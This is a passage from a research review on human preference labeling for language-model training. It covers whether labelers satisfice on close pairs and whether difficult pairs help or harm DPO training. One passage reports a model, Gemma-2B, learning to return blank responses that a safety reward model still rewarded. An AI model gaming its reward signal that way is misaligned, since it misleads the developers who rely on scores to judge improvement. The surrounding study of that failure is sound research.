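Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Here, the software tends to have underestimated the gap between the two options that look closest. In a simulation of 1,000 respondents, a feature with a true value of 10 came out 18% too high and one with a value of 100 came out 12% too high. When they kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which confirms that it came from the link between earlier errors and later questions.

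Close pairs were also inefficient for ratings. Making the answer hard to predict helps when people can only pick a winner, but not when they give a rating, because a rating shows the size of the gap directly. In the simulations, the adaptive questions were about 26% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal set.

Hauser and Toubia reanalyzed data on laptop bags in which 80 people had answered adaptive questions and 88 had answered fixed ones. The estimated response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions, which doesn't support the idea that people answer near-ties more carefully. The comparison is less direct than the one in the end-of-life survey because the two groups contained different people.

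The bias depends on the type of answer. When Hauser and Toubia simulated an adaptive method that asked people to choose rather than rate, they found no significant bias of this kind and no loss of efficiency. A developer may therefore avoid the problem by recording only which output won, instead of using the strength of each preference to pick the next query. Hauser and Toubia consider the bias modest in most cases, about as large as ordinary response error.

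### From feature lists to chatbot responses

The calculation about consistency applies directly to AI labeling, because it depends only on the formula that both fields use. If active selection halves the number of labels a developer needs, that reduction disappears once consistency (β) is about 29% lower on the selected queries than on ordinary ones. The size of the drop measured in choice experiments is harder to apply to AI labeling, because reading two chatbot responses is a different task from comparing two tickets.

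In a choice experiment, tickets list their price and transfer time, so people can compare them in seconds. A labeler has to read a 356-word answer about necklaces to judge how complete, accurate or relevant it is, but can see at a glance that it is long. Choosing by one visible feature saves labelers far more work than it saves participants in a choice experiment, so labelers are probably more tempted to do it.

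The shortcut may also do more damage when labelers compare texts. Someone who always picks the cheapest care plan at least saves money, which they presumably value, but a labeler who always picks the longer response may not be picking a better one. The shortcut is harder to detect too, because a researcher who writes the options knows every feature on which they differ, whereas a developer has to guess which features of a text the labeler noticed.

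Researchers in choice experiments can also set the price of a ticket to create the exact trade-off they want. A developer usually has to pick from responses that a model has already written, and in some of the nearly tied pairs, the two responses will be almost identical. The experiments on efficient designs mostly concern balanced trade-offs, so they provide little evidence about how people treat almost identical responses.

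A review by Ribeiro and colleagues found that adding questions usually has little effect on people's choices, while adding features almost always affects them, and some people begin to ignore some of the features. Jonker and colleagues, who tested easier layouts for such questions, warn that efficient designs can also tire people and make them drop out. Most participants in these experiments answered at most a few dozen questions, so the finding about the number of questions may not hold for a labeler who spends whole working days comparing texts.

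## Do labelers of AI outputs take shortcuts on close pairs?

When labelers compare AI outputs, they change their minds more often about choices they consider close. Many of them also skim. Satisficing could explain both facts, but so could other things, and the little evidence about effort suggests that labelers work slightly harder on contested pairs.

### Slight preferences are less stable

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had access to personal information about them for only one of the responses. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the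 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is very small. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The true probability is probably higher, because the answers came from only ten people.

Even if the difference is real, the Bradley-Terry formula can explain it without assuming that labelers take shortcuts. Someone who picks the better response 71% of the time will repeat a choice about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), and someone who picks it 85% of the time will do so about 74% of the time. These accuracy rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.9 and 1.7. Attentive labelers would therefore produce the observed repeat rates if the "much better" pairs were about twice as far apart in reward as the close pairs. The calculation ignores people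 who changed their answer to "about the same", which the researchers didn't count as the same preference.

Few of these pairs can have been near-copies, because the researchers used an AI model to select pairs with substantial differences. The participants also had some reason to care, since the responses answered their own questions. Even so, about a quarter of their strong preferences changed within three days.

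Larger datasets seldom report reliability by how strongly labelers said they preferred one output. Some report it by a difference in quality that the researchers built in or estimated. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents to standards they called excellent, good and intermediate. In a subset of 300 comparisons, practicing lawyers chose the excellent document over the intermediate one 74.4% of the time and over the good one 64.2% of the time. The formula also predicts this pattern.

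*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did not find that people agreed less on close pairs. People judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and the researchers grouped the pairs by the gap between the scores an AI judge had given them. Agreement between people was 58.4% for small gaps, 51.5% for medium ones and 58.3% for large ones. The AI judge's scores may not reflect what persuades people, so the pairs it scored as close may not have been close for them.

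Labelers can also disagree when neither thinks the choice is close. Zhang and colleagues found that labelers had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2. These make up more than a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and over 60% in HelpSteer2. A developer who treats disagreement as a sign of a near-tie would misread many of the pairs where labelers disagree.

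### Other reasons for an unreliable answer

A labeler may give an unstable or mistaken answer for at least five reasons other than satisficing. Each predicts something that satisficing doesn't:

| Explanation | What would set it apart from satisficing |
|---|---|
| The outputs are nearly equal in value | Mistakes favor neither the longer output nor the one on a particular side, and more effort doesn't make answers more stable |
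| The labeler can't see or check the difference | Labelers who try hard still miss it, while experts or people with a search tool find it |
| The labeler is ambivalent | They take their time and can give reasons for both choices, and their answers settle once someone tells them which quality matters more |
| The labeler reads the criterion differently | They give the same answer again later, but change it when they see a clearer definition |
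| The labeler has no opinion | Answers stay unstable even with effort, and the labeler says they have no preference if the form allows it |

Satisficing should differ from all of these in that labelers would put in less effort than the query needs, and would answer better if they had a reason to try harder. If difficulty causes the shortcuts, labelers would also rely more on surface features as queries got harder.

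A retest can't separate most of these explanations. Someone comparing two equally good outputs, someone with no opinion and someone clicking at random will all repeat their choice about half the time. Relying on a cue doesn't prove that a labeler is satisficing either, because a conscientious labeler who can't check a medical claim may go by how confident it sounds. A researcher has to measure effort as well to tell this labeler from a satisficer.

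There is evidence for several of the rival explanations. Zhang and colleagues attributed 14% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2 at least partly to errors in a response, which some labelers may have missed or considered unimportant. About a fifth of each sample involved an ambiguous request. In one, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a reliable server, while the other displays a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so a labeler could choose either after careful thought.

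In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) had 31 people compare 4,027 pairs of AI-generated music clips. For each pair, people chose the clip that followed the instructions better and the clip that was better as music, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. They were less confident in the 718 cases where the two choices conflicted, even though each question asked about only one quality. Average confidence in those cases was 3.2 for instructions and 3.3 for musical quality, compared with about 3.7 for both when the same clip won on both counts. The confidence ratings don't measure how carefully people listened.

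A labeler who chooses "tie" may have a preference, because satisficers can use the button to avoid thinking, much as survey respondents use "don't know". In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties hid real differences in quality. Frequent ties could come from low effort, less ability to see differences, or a higher standard for what counts as a difference.

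### What labelers read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) takes the closest look at effort. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and had three people judge each one. They recruited 300 people and paid each $3 to judge ten pairs. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers estimate which words each person had read and for how long. They called the resulting dataset PreferRead.

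Readers rarely skipped the beginning of a response but often skipped words toward the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues call this cognitive economy, and it resembles weak satisficing.

Stopping early doesn't have to cause an error, though. If the first sentence of a response shows a misunderstanding of the question, the rest is unlikely to fix it, so a labeler who stops there may make the same choice as a careful one. In PreferRead, the share of words that people read was almost the same whether they agreed with another labeler (58%) or not (57%). Agreement is an imperfect test, because two people who stop at the same point can miss the same mistake. The researchers also removed the 1.9% of trials in which someone had read less than a tenth of the words. Some of these were probably accidental clicks,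 but others would have been cases of strong satisficing.

Labelers who disagreed with each other read the responses more slowly than those who agreed, spending 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. If they had given up on contested pairs, they should have read them faster. They also moved between the prompt and the two responses slightly more often. In about 18% of trials, a labeler went back and forth between the responses, and this was more common among those who disagreed.

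Rereading in general, by contrast, was more common among people who agreed, probably because most rereading was a final check, whereas going back and forth looks more like indecision. Among readers who went back to anything, 74% finished on the response they then chose.

These results are evidence against the idea that labelers generally rush through contested pairs. They don't rule out a smaller group that does, because very slow readers can raise the average enough to hide people who gave up. The difference is also only 7%, and slow readers may simply be less reliable judges. A stronger analysis would compare how the same person reads pairs of known difficulty. PreferRead comes closest to this by comparing pairs according to how similar the two responses were in meaning, and people reread no more when the responses were similar. But similar responses can differ greatly in value if one contains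 a serious mistake.

Careful reading doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. In one PreferRead item, a user asks for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other is longer and says that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. One labeler lingered on that odd phrase, so evidently saw it, but still chose the longer response.

The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues probably skimmed as well, despite their expertise. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 475 words, but in half of the comparisons one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had often read it already, but even the combined time for three comparisons seems short for three documents of this length. The researchers acknowledge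 that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they used rules of thumb, such as favoring the longer document.

Ma and colleagues also recorded how long people listened. The median clip was 30 seconds long, and the median listening time was 13.5 seconds. People listened somewhat longer to longer clips, but the correlation was only 0.28, so clip length accounted for about 8% of the variation in listening time. The researchers conclude that people adjusted their listening to the difficulty of the sample. That is plausible, but they didn't measure difficulty, and listening time may have varied for other reasons, such as boredom, personal habit or a strong first impression.

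Their reward model's accuracy hints that first impressions mattered. For clips longer than two minutes, a version given only the first ten seconds predicted people's musical preferences correctly 76.0% of the time, and one given the first two minutes did so 73.7% of the time. The extra music didn't help, as we would expect if people had decided early. On a different dataset, where users of a public website compared songs, more music did improve accuracy for clips of this length, from 59.5% to 67.3%. The first test had only 154 pairs, so the contrast may not mean much.

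### Arbitrary answers to easy questions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many unstable answers come from people who had no preference to report. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no underlying preference, so it carries no information about their values. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, so it carries some information but may change with context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as someone misunderstanding it or not reading the response. A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

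They looked for these types in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100 instead of choosing between two outputs. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, the researchers found 683 cases of one person scoring two nearly identical items. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another saw an accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache, and scored it 89 the first time and 15 the second.

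In one case classified as a constructed preference, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time. In another case, classified as an artifact, a chatbot merely repeated the user's words. One person scored this reply 1 and later 47, which suggests that they didn't read it properly the second time.

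The 57% share of non-attitudes describes only these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores were far apart, so it doesn't estimate how many labels in PRISM are meaningless. Their classification also depends on judging whether the content gave people any basis for a preference. They report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from how they defined the category. A person who dragged the slider to a random point to finish sooner would have left the same record as one who had no opinion.

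The greetings complicate any simple link between difficulty and bad answers. "Hello" takes a second to read and contains nothing to check. In Krosnick's formula, low difficulty should reduce satisficing, so if these scores are shortcuts, low motivation is the more likely cause. Or the task may be hard in a way the formula doesn't cover, because people have no clear basis for deciding whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100. Choosing between two greetings would avoid the need to pick a number, but the choice might be just as arbitrary. Either way, a developer who removed all the difficult queries would still get some arbitrary answers.

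In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, yet the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other, but people rated it at least 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases.

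People with above-median consistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the results toward permissiveness instead of canceling out.

That result has other possible explanations. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce some of the correlation. Removing any large group of raters would also flip some close majorities. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal for a safety dataset, but not that the removed raters were wrong.

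Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. Inconsistency also depends on wording and content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain. This is a good reply to the claim that a few careless people caused the problem, but a weaker reply to satisficing, because a person who satisfices only on some items will pass an attention check and do well on the clear ones. Shortcuts that depend on difficulty would also make inconsistency vary with content. Ghafouri and colleagues name order effects as the sign of satisficing to look for, but their main tests use repeated items and changed wording.

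People can be only weakly committed to a choice they have just made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 labelers compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. The labelers failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When then shown a response that called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

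These people may have read the responses and still missed the swaps. Wu compares the result to an older experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed about 87% of the swaps, even though looking at a face takes little effort. Some labelers also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they remembered something of it. Missed swaps may therefore result from weak preferences, poor memory for a choice or trust in the website as much as from a lack of effort. Wu found that AI judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their first preference had been weak. That doesn't show whether people also miss more swaps on close pairs, but the same method could easily test this directly.

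### Do surface cues matter more when outputs are close?

Labelers often favor longer responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, people slightly preferred the longer of two responses. This preference grew with the difference in length, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because the longest responses contained gibberish. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) also found that people preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. People who notice gibberish and repetition can't be going by length alone. But neither study shows whether length matters more when two responses are close in quality, as it would if labelers used it as a shortcut on close pairs.

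It is hard to test whether labelers use length as a shortcut on close pairs, because they may also value length in itself, as if each longer response earned a fixed bonus. With a bonus of 1, the longer of two otherwise equal responses wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. If the longer response is already better by 3, the same bonus raises its win rate only from 95% to 98%. Length would therefore seem to matter much more on close pairs even if the labeler judged every pair the same way.

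Alternatively, the labeler may sometimes skip the comparison and pick the longer response. In the earlier model of shortcuts, this happens on a share s of queries. Suppose a researcher could switch which response is longer, from A to B, without changing the quality of either. A's share of the choices would fall by exactly s, however far apart the responses were in value. If s is 20%, the drop is 20 points for both a near-tie and an easy pair. A bigger drop on close pairs could then mean either that the labeler takes more shortcuts on them or that the labeler gives length a fixed bonus, so the researcher would have to check whether the drop exceeds what a fixed bonus predicts.

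Yang and colleagues came close to running this test. In their original data, the better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so they couldn't separate quality from length. They then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned to compare the new pairs.

| Comparison | Chose the excellent document when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter | Drop |
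|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate (180 judgments) | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 points |
| Excellent or good (120 judgments) | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 points |

Reversing the lengths made the lawyers prefer the weaker document slightly more than half the time. If length has an equally strong effect in both directions, it accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance.

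The drop was smaller for the closer pairs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lawyers took more shortcuts when the documents were close in quality. A fixed bonus for length doesn't predict it either. One possible reason is that the pairs with the larger quality gap also differed more in length. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, but only 1.4 times as long as good ones. In the original comparisons, however, the size of the length difference had no clear effect, and the lawyers seemed to respond mainly to which document was longer.

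The result is too uncertain to settle the question. The 95% confidence intervals for the two drops are 15 to 47 points and 4 to 34 points, so the true drop could easily be larger for the close pairs. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker documents, since a longer legal analysis can cover more issues, so some of the apparent bias toward length could be a correct judgment of quality. But this is the closest to a direct test, and it does not support the idea that labelers rely more on length as the quality gap shrinks.

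The evidence on position is mixed. Wu describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. We would expect this pattern if people used position as a shortcut when the options were tied. The experiment had no condition in which one pair was better, so we can't tell how much a difference in quality would have shrunk the effect.

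PreferRead found no preference for the first or second response. With nearly 3,000 judgments, it would have detected a large effect. If a tenth of the answers had come from people who always clicked on the left, the left response would have won about 55% of the time. But it could have missed an effect as small as the one in the Gallup polls. Because the researchers tested all the pairs together, it could also have missed a stronger effect confined to close pairs. In the study of aesthetic judgments, every annotator chose option A more often than B, at rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. This would point to a position bias if the researchers had shuffled the options, but otherwise A may just have been better more often.

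Kaufmann and colleagues describe a preference for assertive responses when facts are hard to check. That isn't evidence of what people do when two responses are easy to understand and nearly equal in value.

No study appears to have randomly assigned the difficulty of preference queries and then measured whether labelers took more shortcuts on harder ones. Existing datasets can't easily answer this question, because labelers rate a response "slightly better" only after judging the pair, and someone who skimmed both responses may choose that rating because they missed the important difference. The low stability of slight preferences could then result from low effort rather than from the closeness of the pairs.

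To test this properly, researchers could take a good response and introduce errors of known seriousness, some obvious and some hard to find. They would separately vary which response was longer and which side each appeared on, record what labelers read, and repeat some of the queries later. Offering a random half of the labelers a bonus for accuracy would help separate those who couldn't find the error from those who hadn't looked. Shortcuts would be the best explanation if labelers without the bonus read less and relied more on length as the errors became harder to find, and if these changes were smaller among labelers with the bonus.

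## Do close pairs help or harm the trained model?

If labelers answer close pairs unreliably, a developer might leave those pairs out of training. Researchers disagree about whether that would help. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that dropping the most difficult half of a dataset improved the trained model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) found that the most difficult tenth was the best part to keep. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that difficult pairs harmed the trained model under the usual training method but helped it under another.

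The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It compares each response's probability with its probability before this training, and the change serves as an implicit reward:

implicit reward = k × log(probability now / probability before)

The developer sets the constant k. The implicit gap is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. It is large when the model has clearly learned the preference, close to zero when the model hardly distinguishes the two responses, and negative when the model ranks the rejected response higher.

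| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs | Models trained on other pairs from the same dataset predict the label badly | An already trained model has a low or negative implicit gap | AI ratings of the two responses are nearly equal |
| Main models trained | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B as a reward model | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B |
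| Datasets | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7K | UltraFeedback, Skywork, RLHFlow, SHP, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7K |
| Source of the labels | AI | AI for the first three, people for the last two | AI |
| Win rate with all pairs | 15.5% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Win rate with the proposed method | 25.3%, easiest half only | 19.5%, hardest tenth only | 36.7%, different training for the smallest gaps |

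The win rates are for Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. They come from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The three studies used different AI judges, and Qi and colleagues also used a different starting model, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

### Opposite ends of nearly the same ranking

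Gao and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the scores. The score is the DPO loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the label:

loss = −log(sigmoid(implicit gap))

The loss is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.69 for a gap of zero and 3.05 for a gap of −3. The most difficult pairs by this measure are therefore those where the model scores the losing response much higher than the winning one, not the close ones.

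Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the implicit gap and keep those with the lowest values, including negative ones. The loss rises as the gap falls, so with the same scoring model, ranking by loss would put the pairs in essentially the same order. But the loss-based method discards the high-loss pairs, which are the ones Qi and colleagues keep.

Many of the pairs at that end may have a negative gap, meaning that the scoring model rates the rejected response higher. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used an independent reward model to check five popular datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. If the scoring model used by Qi and colleagues also disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels, every pair in the tenth they kept would have a negative gap.

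They argue that these pairs are worth keeping because they change the model most. As in reward-model training, a surprising label produces a larger update. All else being equal, the update is about 20 times as large for a gap of −3 as for a gap of 3. But an update can be large because the label is wrong. They assume that correct labels have gaps of zero or more, but their method also selects pairs with negative gaps. They also argue that a near-tie is informative because its outcome is hard to predict. The same reasoning led to queries about identical options in volume removal.

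Their results are still better than this reasoning suggests. Reward models trained on the selected tenth scored higher than those trained on a random tenth on all five datasets, although models trained on the full dataset did better on four of them. With DPO, the selected tenth had the highest win rate on all four datasets they tried, beating the full dataset by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Pang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 points for a similar win rate, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

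Qi and colleagues also compared their method with Gao and colleagues' method, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the data for each method, while Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also say that Gao and colleagues' method favors pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the procedure Gao and colleagues describe.

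The benefit of dropping difficult pairs is also uncertain. When Pang and colleagues tested that method on Llama-3-8B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%. But AI judges tend to favor long answers, and the win rate adjusted for length was 8.9% with the difficult pairs removed and 9.4% with all pairs, so longer answers probably explain the gain. In the original study, Gao and colleagues used an older AI judge and found that the adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. They acknowledge that their method favors longer responses.

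Both methods also have drawbacks that a chat benchmark can miss. Training without the difficult pairs lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B's score fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Training only on difficult pairs didn't help reasoning either. On the Skywork dataset, the reward model trained on the hardest tenth scored 61% on reasoning, compared with 84% for the full dataset and 63% for a random tenth.

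The direct conflict over UltraFeedback remains, and the scoring models may explain part of it. A model trained on half of a dataset has learned that dataset's patterns, so a high loss may identify labels that contradict the rest of the data. An outside model may assign a small gap to preferences it hasn't learned yet. However, Qi and colleagues tried three pairs of scoring models, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9%, so the choice among outside models made little difference.

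### Are the difficult labels simply wrong?

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's ability, and that wrong labels aren't the main cause. In one test, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla-7K pairs, and performance still fell when Mistral-7B reached those pairs in training.

This result shows that most of the labels weren't wrong, but a large minority could still have been. If a quarter were wrong, reversing all the labels would correct that quarter and make the other three-quarters wrong. The test also can't detect guessing, because if the original labels on these pairs were random, reversing them would leave them just as random and bring no benefit.

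Better evidence comes from reversing only the labels that a reward model identified as mistakes in UltraFeedback, which raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%. Dropping the difficult half of the data instead raised it to 28.9%. The reward model can't identify every mistake, especially on close pairs, but the small gain from reversing labels suggests that clearly wrong labels cause only part of the harm.

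They also trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 ten times each on the Argilla-7K pairs, ordered from easy to difficult. The 3-billion-parameter model did best when training stopped after about 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion one after about 71%, and the 14-billion one after about 81%. This fits the claim that larger models can learn from harder examples. It would also fit if larger models tolerate bad labels better, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

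Examples from the dataset support both explanations. Near the point where Mistral-7B's performance began to decline, the labels were correct but the tasks needed particular skills, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs had plainly bad labels. In one pair, the task was to add punctuation to a short travel headline. The rejected response only punctuates the headline, while the chosen one also adds a paragraph about the scenery of the Pacific coast.

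A human labeler would probably decide that last query in seconds. The addition is also easy to judge with a calculator, and the translation is easy for someone who knows both languages. These pairs were difficult because of Mistral-7B's abilities or what it had learned from the other labels. Removing them might not remove the queries on which people are most tempted to take shortcuts.

### When the ratings are close

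Pang and colleagues come closest to testing close pairs in the sense used for labelers, because they define difficulty by how similarly AI models had rated the two responses. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. The trained models performed steadily worse as the gap shrank.

DPO may handle similar responses badly because it rewards only the difference between their likelihoods. It can widen that difference by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. When two responses share most of their text, making the rejected one less likely can easily make the preferred one less likely too.

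Their alternative, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, training the model to reproduce the chosen response without comparing it to the rejected one. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO for Llama-3-8B, and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama model's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

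This change also affects how much harm labeler errors do. If two responses are nearly equally good, a labeler who picks the slightly worse one still gives the model a good text to imitate, whereas DPO would teach the model to prefer the worse response. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduces the harm from mistakes on true near-ties, but only by ignoring the labeler's comparison. It gives less protection when a response contains a serious error that is hard to find, because if the labeler misses the error and picks that response, the model learns to copy it.

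The improvement also depends on treating only a small set of pairs this way. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half of the pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, the length-adjusted win rate dropped to 3.8%, roughly where the model had started. To test the effect of rating errors, they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, which lowered the win rate from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO. A developer would therefore need to identify close pairs quite accurately to benefit.

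They also trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, so the labels contained little or no information about quality. Llama-3-8B's unadjusted win rate fell from 10.2% before training to 6.3% after training on pairs of good responses and 7.6% after training on pairs of poor ones. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% with good pairs and 1.9% with poor pairs. Training on tied pairs can therefore make a model worse, but it doesn't always.

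### Gaps depend on who measures them

Pang and colleagues report a clear relationship between rating gaps and the held-out loss that Gao and colleagues use. Gao and colleagues found almost no useful relationship, because the rating gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. *Less is More* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and gaps measured by an external reward model, but the implicit gaps of two related language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, agreed strongly. Similar models may therefore agree on which pairs are hard without agreeing with a separate judge, let alone with a person.

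Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use this disagreement to select pairs. Earlier studies had recommended both large judged gaps and small implicit gaps, so they combined the two:

alignment potential = size of the judged gap − size of the implicit gap

A pair scores highly if the gap between its two responses is large according to the judge but small according to the model being trained. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by this measure than on pairs selected by either gap alone or a random 40%. The judge was an AI reward model, which also labeled the pairs.

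The formula ignores the sign of the implicit gap, which helps it avoid some bad labels. In one pair, the reward model favored a wrong answer by 6.2 points, and the language model favored the correct one by 5.5. Counting the sign would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the pair would look extremely valuable. Ignoring it gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below average, so the method tends to leave the pair out.

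This rule selects pairs close to the ideal query under information gain, where the model is uncertain of the answer and the labeler is sure. It also explains why large-gap and small-gap results can both be right, since the judge and the model measure different things. It doesn't fully explain why the method from Qi and colleagues, which keeps pairs with strongly negative implicit gaps, succeeds.

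A developer with human labelers can't apply the rule directly, because nobody knows how large a difference the labeler will see until the labeler answers. An AI judge could estimate that difference in advance. But if the judge misses a hidden error, the estimate will be wrong on the queries where a careful human answer would be most useful.

### Random choice in online training

The studies described so far chose from existing labels. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and a judge labels some of them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested whether active selection helps in this setting. The researchers used four small language models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

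The active rule first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were most uncertain and then, from those prompts, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps. It therefore didn't test close pairs, and its failure doesn't show that they are useless.

Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in 10 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to follow instructions using GPT-5's labels, the version trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons with the model from before this training. The version trained on actively selected pairs won 49.0%, so by this measure the training did not improve it.

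The researchers suggest that random pairs worked well because a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and relevant. On this account, training mostly adjusts style, and almost any sample of pairs is enough for that. They also point out that active selection took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle compared with 9. That delay is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free, but the extra three minutes may matter much less when each label requires an expert's time.

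Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. On the harmlessness task, with the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and none with actively selected pairs. However, the random runs varied a great deal, and each method had only three runs.

Win rates can also hide such failures. Gemma-2B, for example, gradually learned to return empty responses. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were blank, yet Beaver still preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time. A selection rule can therefore raise this kind of score without improving the model.

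### What happens with human labels

An AI judge doesn't get tired or lose interest, so results based on AI labels aren't evidence of whether people take shortcuts. They can show how labels on different pairs affect a model, but human labels on those pairs might contain different errors.

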